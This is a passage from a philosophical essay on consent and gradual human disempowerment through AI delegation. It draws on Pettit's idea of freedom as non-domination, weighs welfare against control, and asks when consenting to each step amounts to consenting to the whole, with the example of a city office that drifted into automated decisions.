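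In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so at any moment and the slave has to keep him in a good mood. Comfortable people whose income and safety depended on AI systems, or on the owners of those systems, would be in a similar position if they could not hold the systems or their owners to account.

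Having power over others doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who tells the players how to train and where to play. The team consents and benefits, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales also distinguishes losing the ability to build a good life from losing influence over civilisation. People could lose only their influence, and some might consider that an acceptable trade.

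People who gave up some control in return for such gains wouldn't be irrational. One vote among tens of millions gives a person very little control over her country, and she might gladly exchange it for a cure for her child's illness. Millions of people have moved to the Gulf states for higher wages, although they have almost no political rights there. For a Bengali peasant, who had no say under the Nawab either, the quality of government probably mattered much more than who governed.

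Pettit's argument doesn't show that these people are wrong to value welfare more highly than control. But control also helps people keep their welfare. A migrant worker who loses her job in Dubai can usually go home, whereas humanity would have no other country to return to. One vote is worth little, but if everyone sold theirs, nobody could vote out a government that stopped providing the cure. So preferring welfare to control is reasonable only if something else secures that welfare.

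### When does consent to each step amount to consent to the whole?

A patient can't call off an operation halfway through, but if the surgeon explained it properly beforehand, she has consented to all of it. Someone who hires a cleaner one week at a time has never agreed to ten years of cleaning, but he can't complain after ten years that nobody asked him, because he could have stopped at the end of any week.

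People who consent to each step in a series can be consenting to the whole if they understand from the start where it is likely to lead and accept that. They can also be doing so if they see what the earlier steps have done and remain able to refuse the next one without serious hardship. A threat undermines both kinds of consent. Fearon's defender foresees every loss and gives way each time, but only because the alternative is war.

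The father easily passes the test, and so do most people who ask Claude for advice. A user who says she can't get through the day without Claude is harder to judge, and the loyalty of some GPT-4o users shows that attachment can make even a chatbot hard to give up. A haulage company that must delegate to AI or go bankrupt legally consents to delegating, but that is weak evidence that it would choose an industry run by AI.

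The city's director meets neither condition. She agreed to a sorting tool, then to recommendations, then to automatic decisions, and nobody asked her at the beginning whether she wanted an office that could no longer assess a claim. By the time she could see what the steps added up to, refusing the next one would have meant a backlog of more than a year. The council could have solved this by voting on the likely end result before the first step, or by paying for enough trained clerks that she could still refuse.

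Consent also covers only the people who give it and those they have the right to decide for. An elected council may accept some losses on behalf of applicants if they can appeal and the next council can reverse the decision. It has much less right to commit people who can't yet vote to an arrangement that nobody will be able to undo. Voters in an attacking country can't consent on behalf of people in the area it targets.

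People can gain at every step and still be encroached upon. This happens when another party's control grows along with their gains, and they lose the power to refuse before they have had a real chance to decide whether to accept the steps as a whole.
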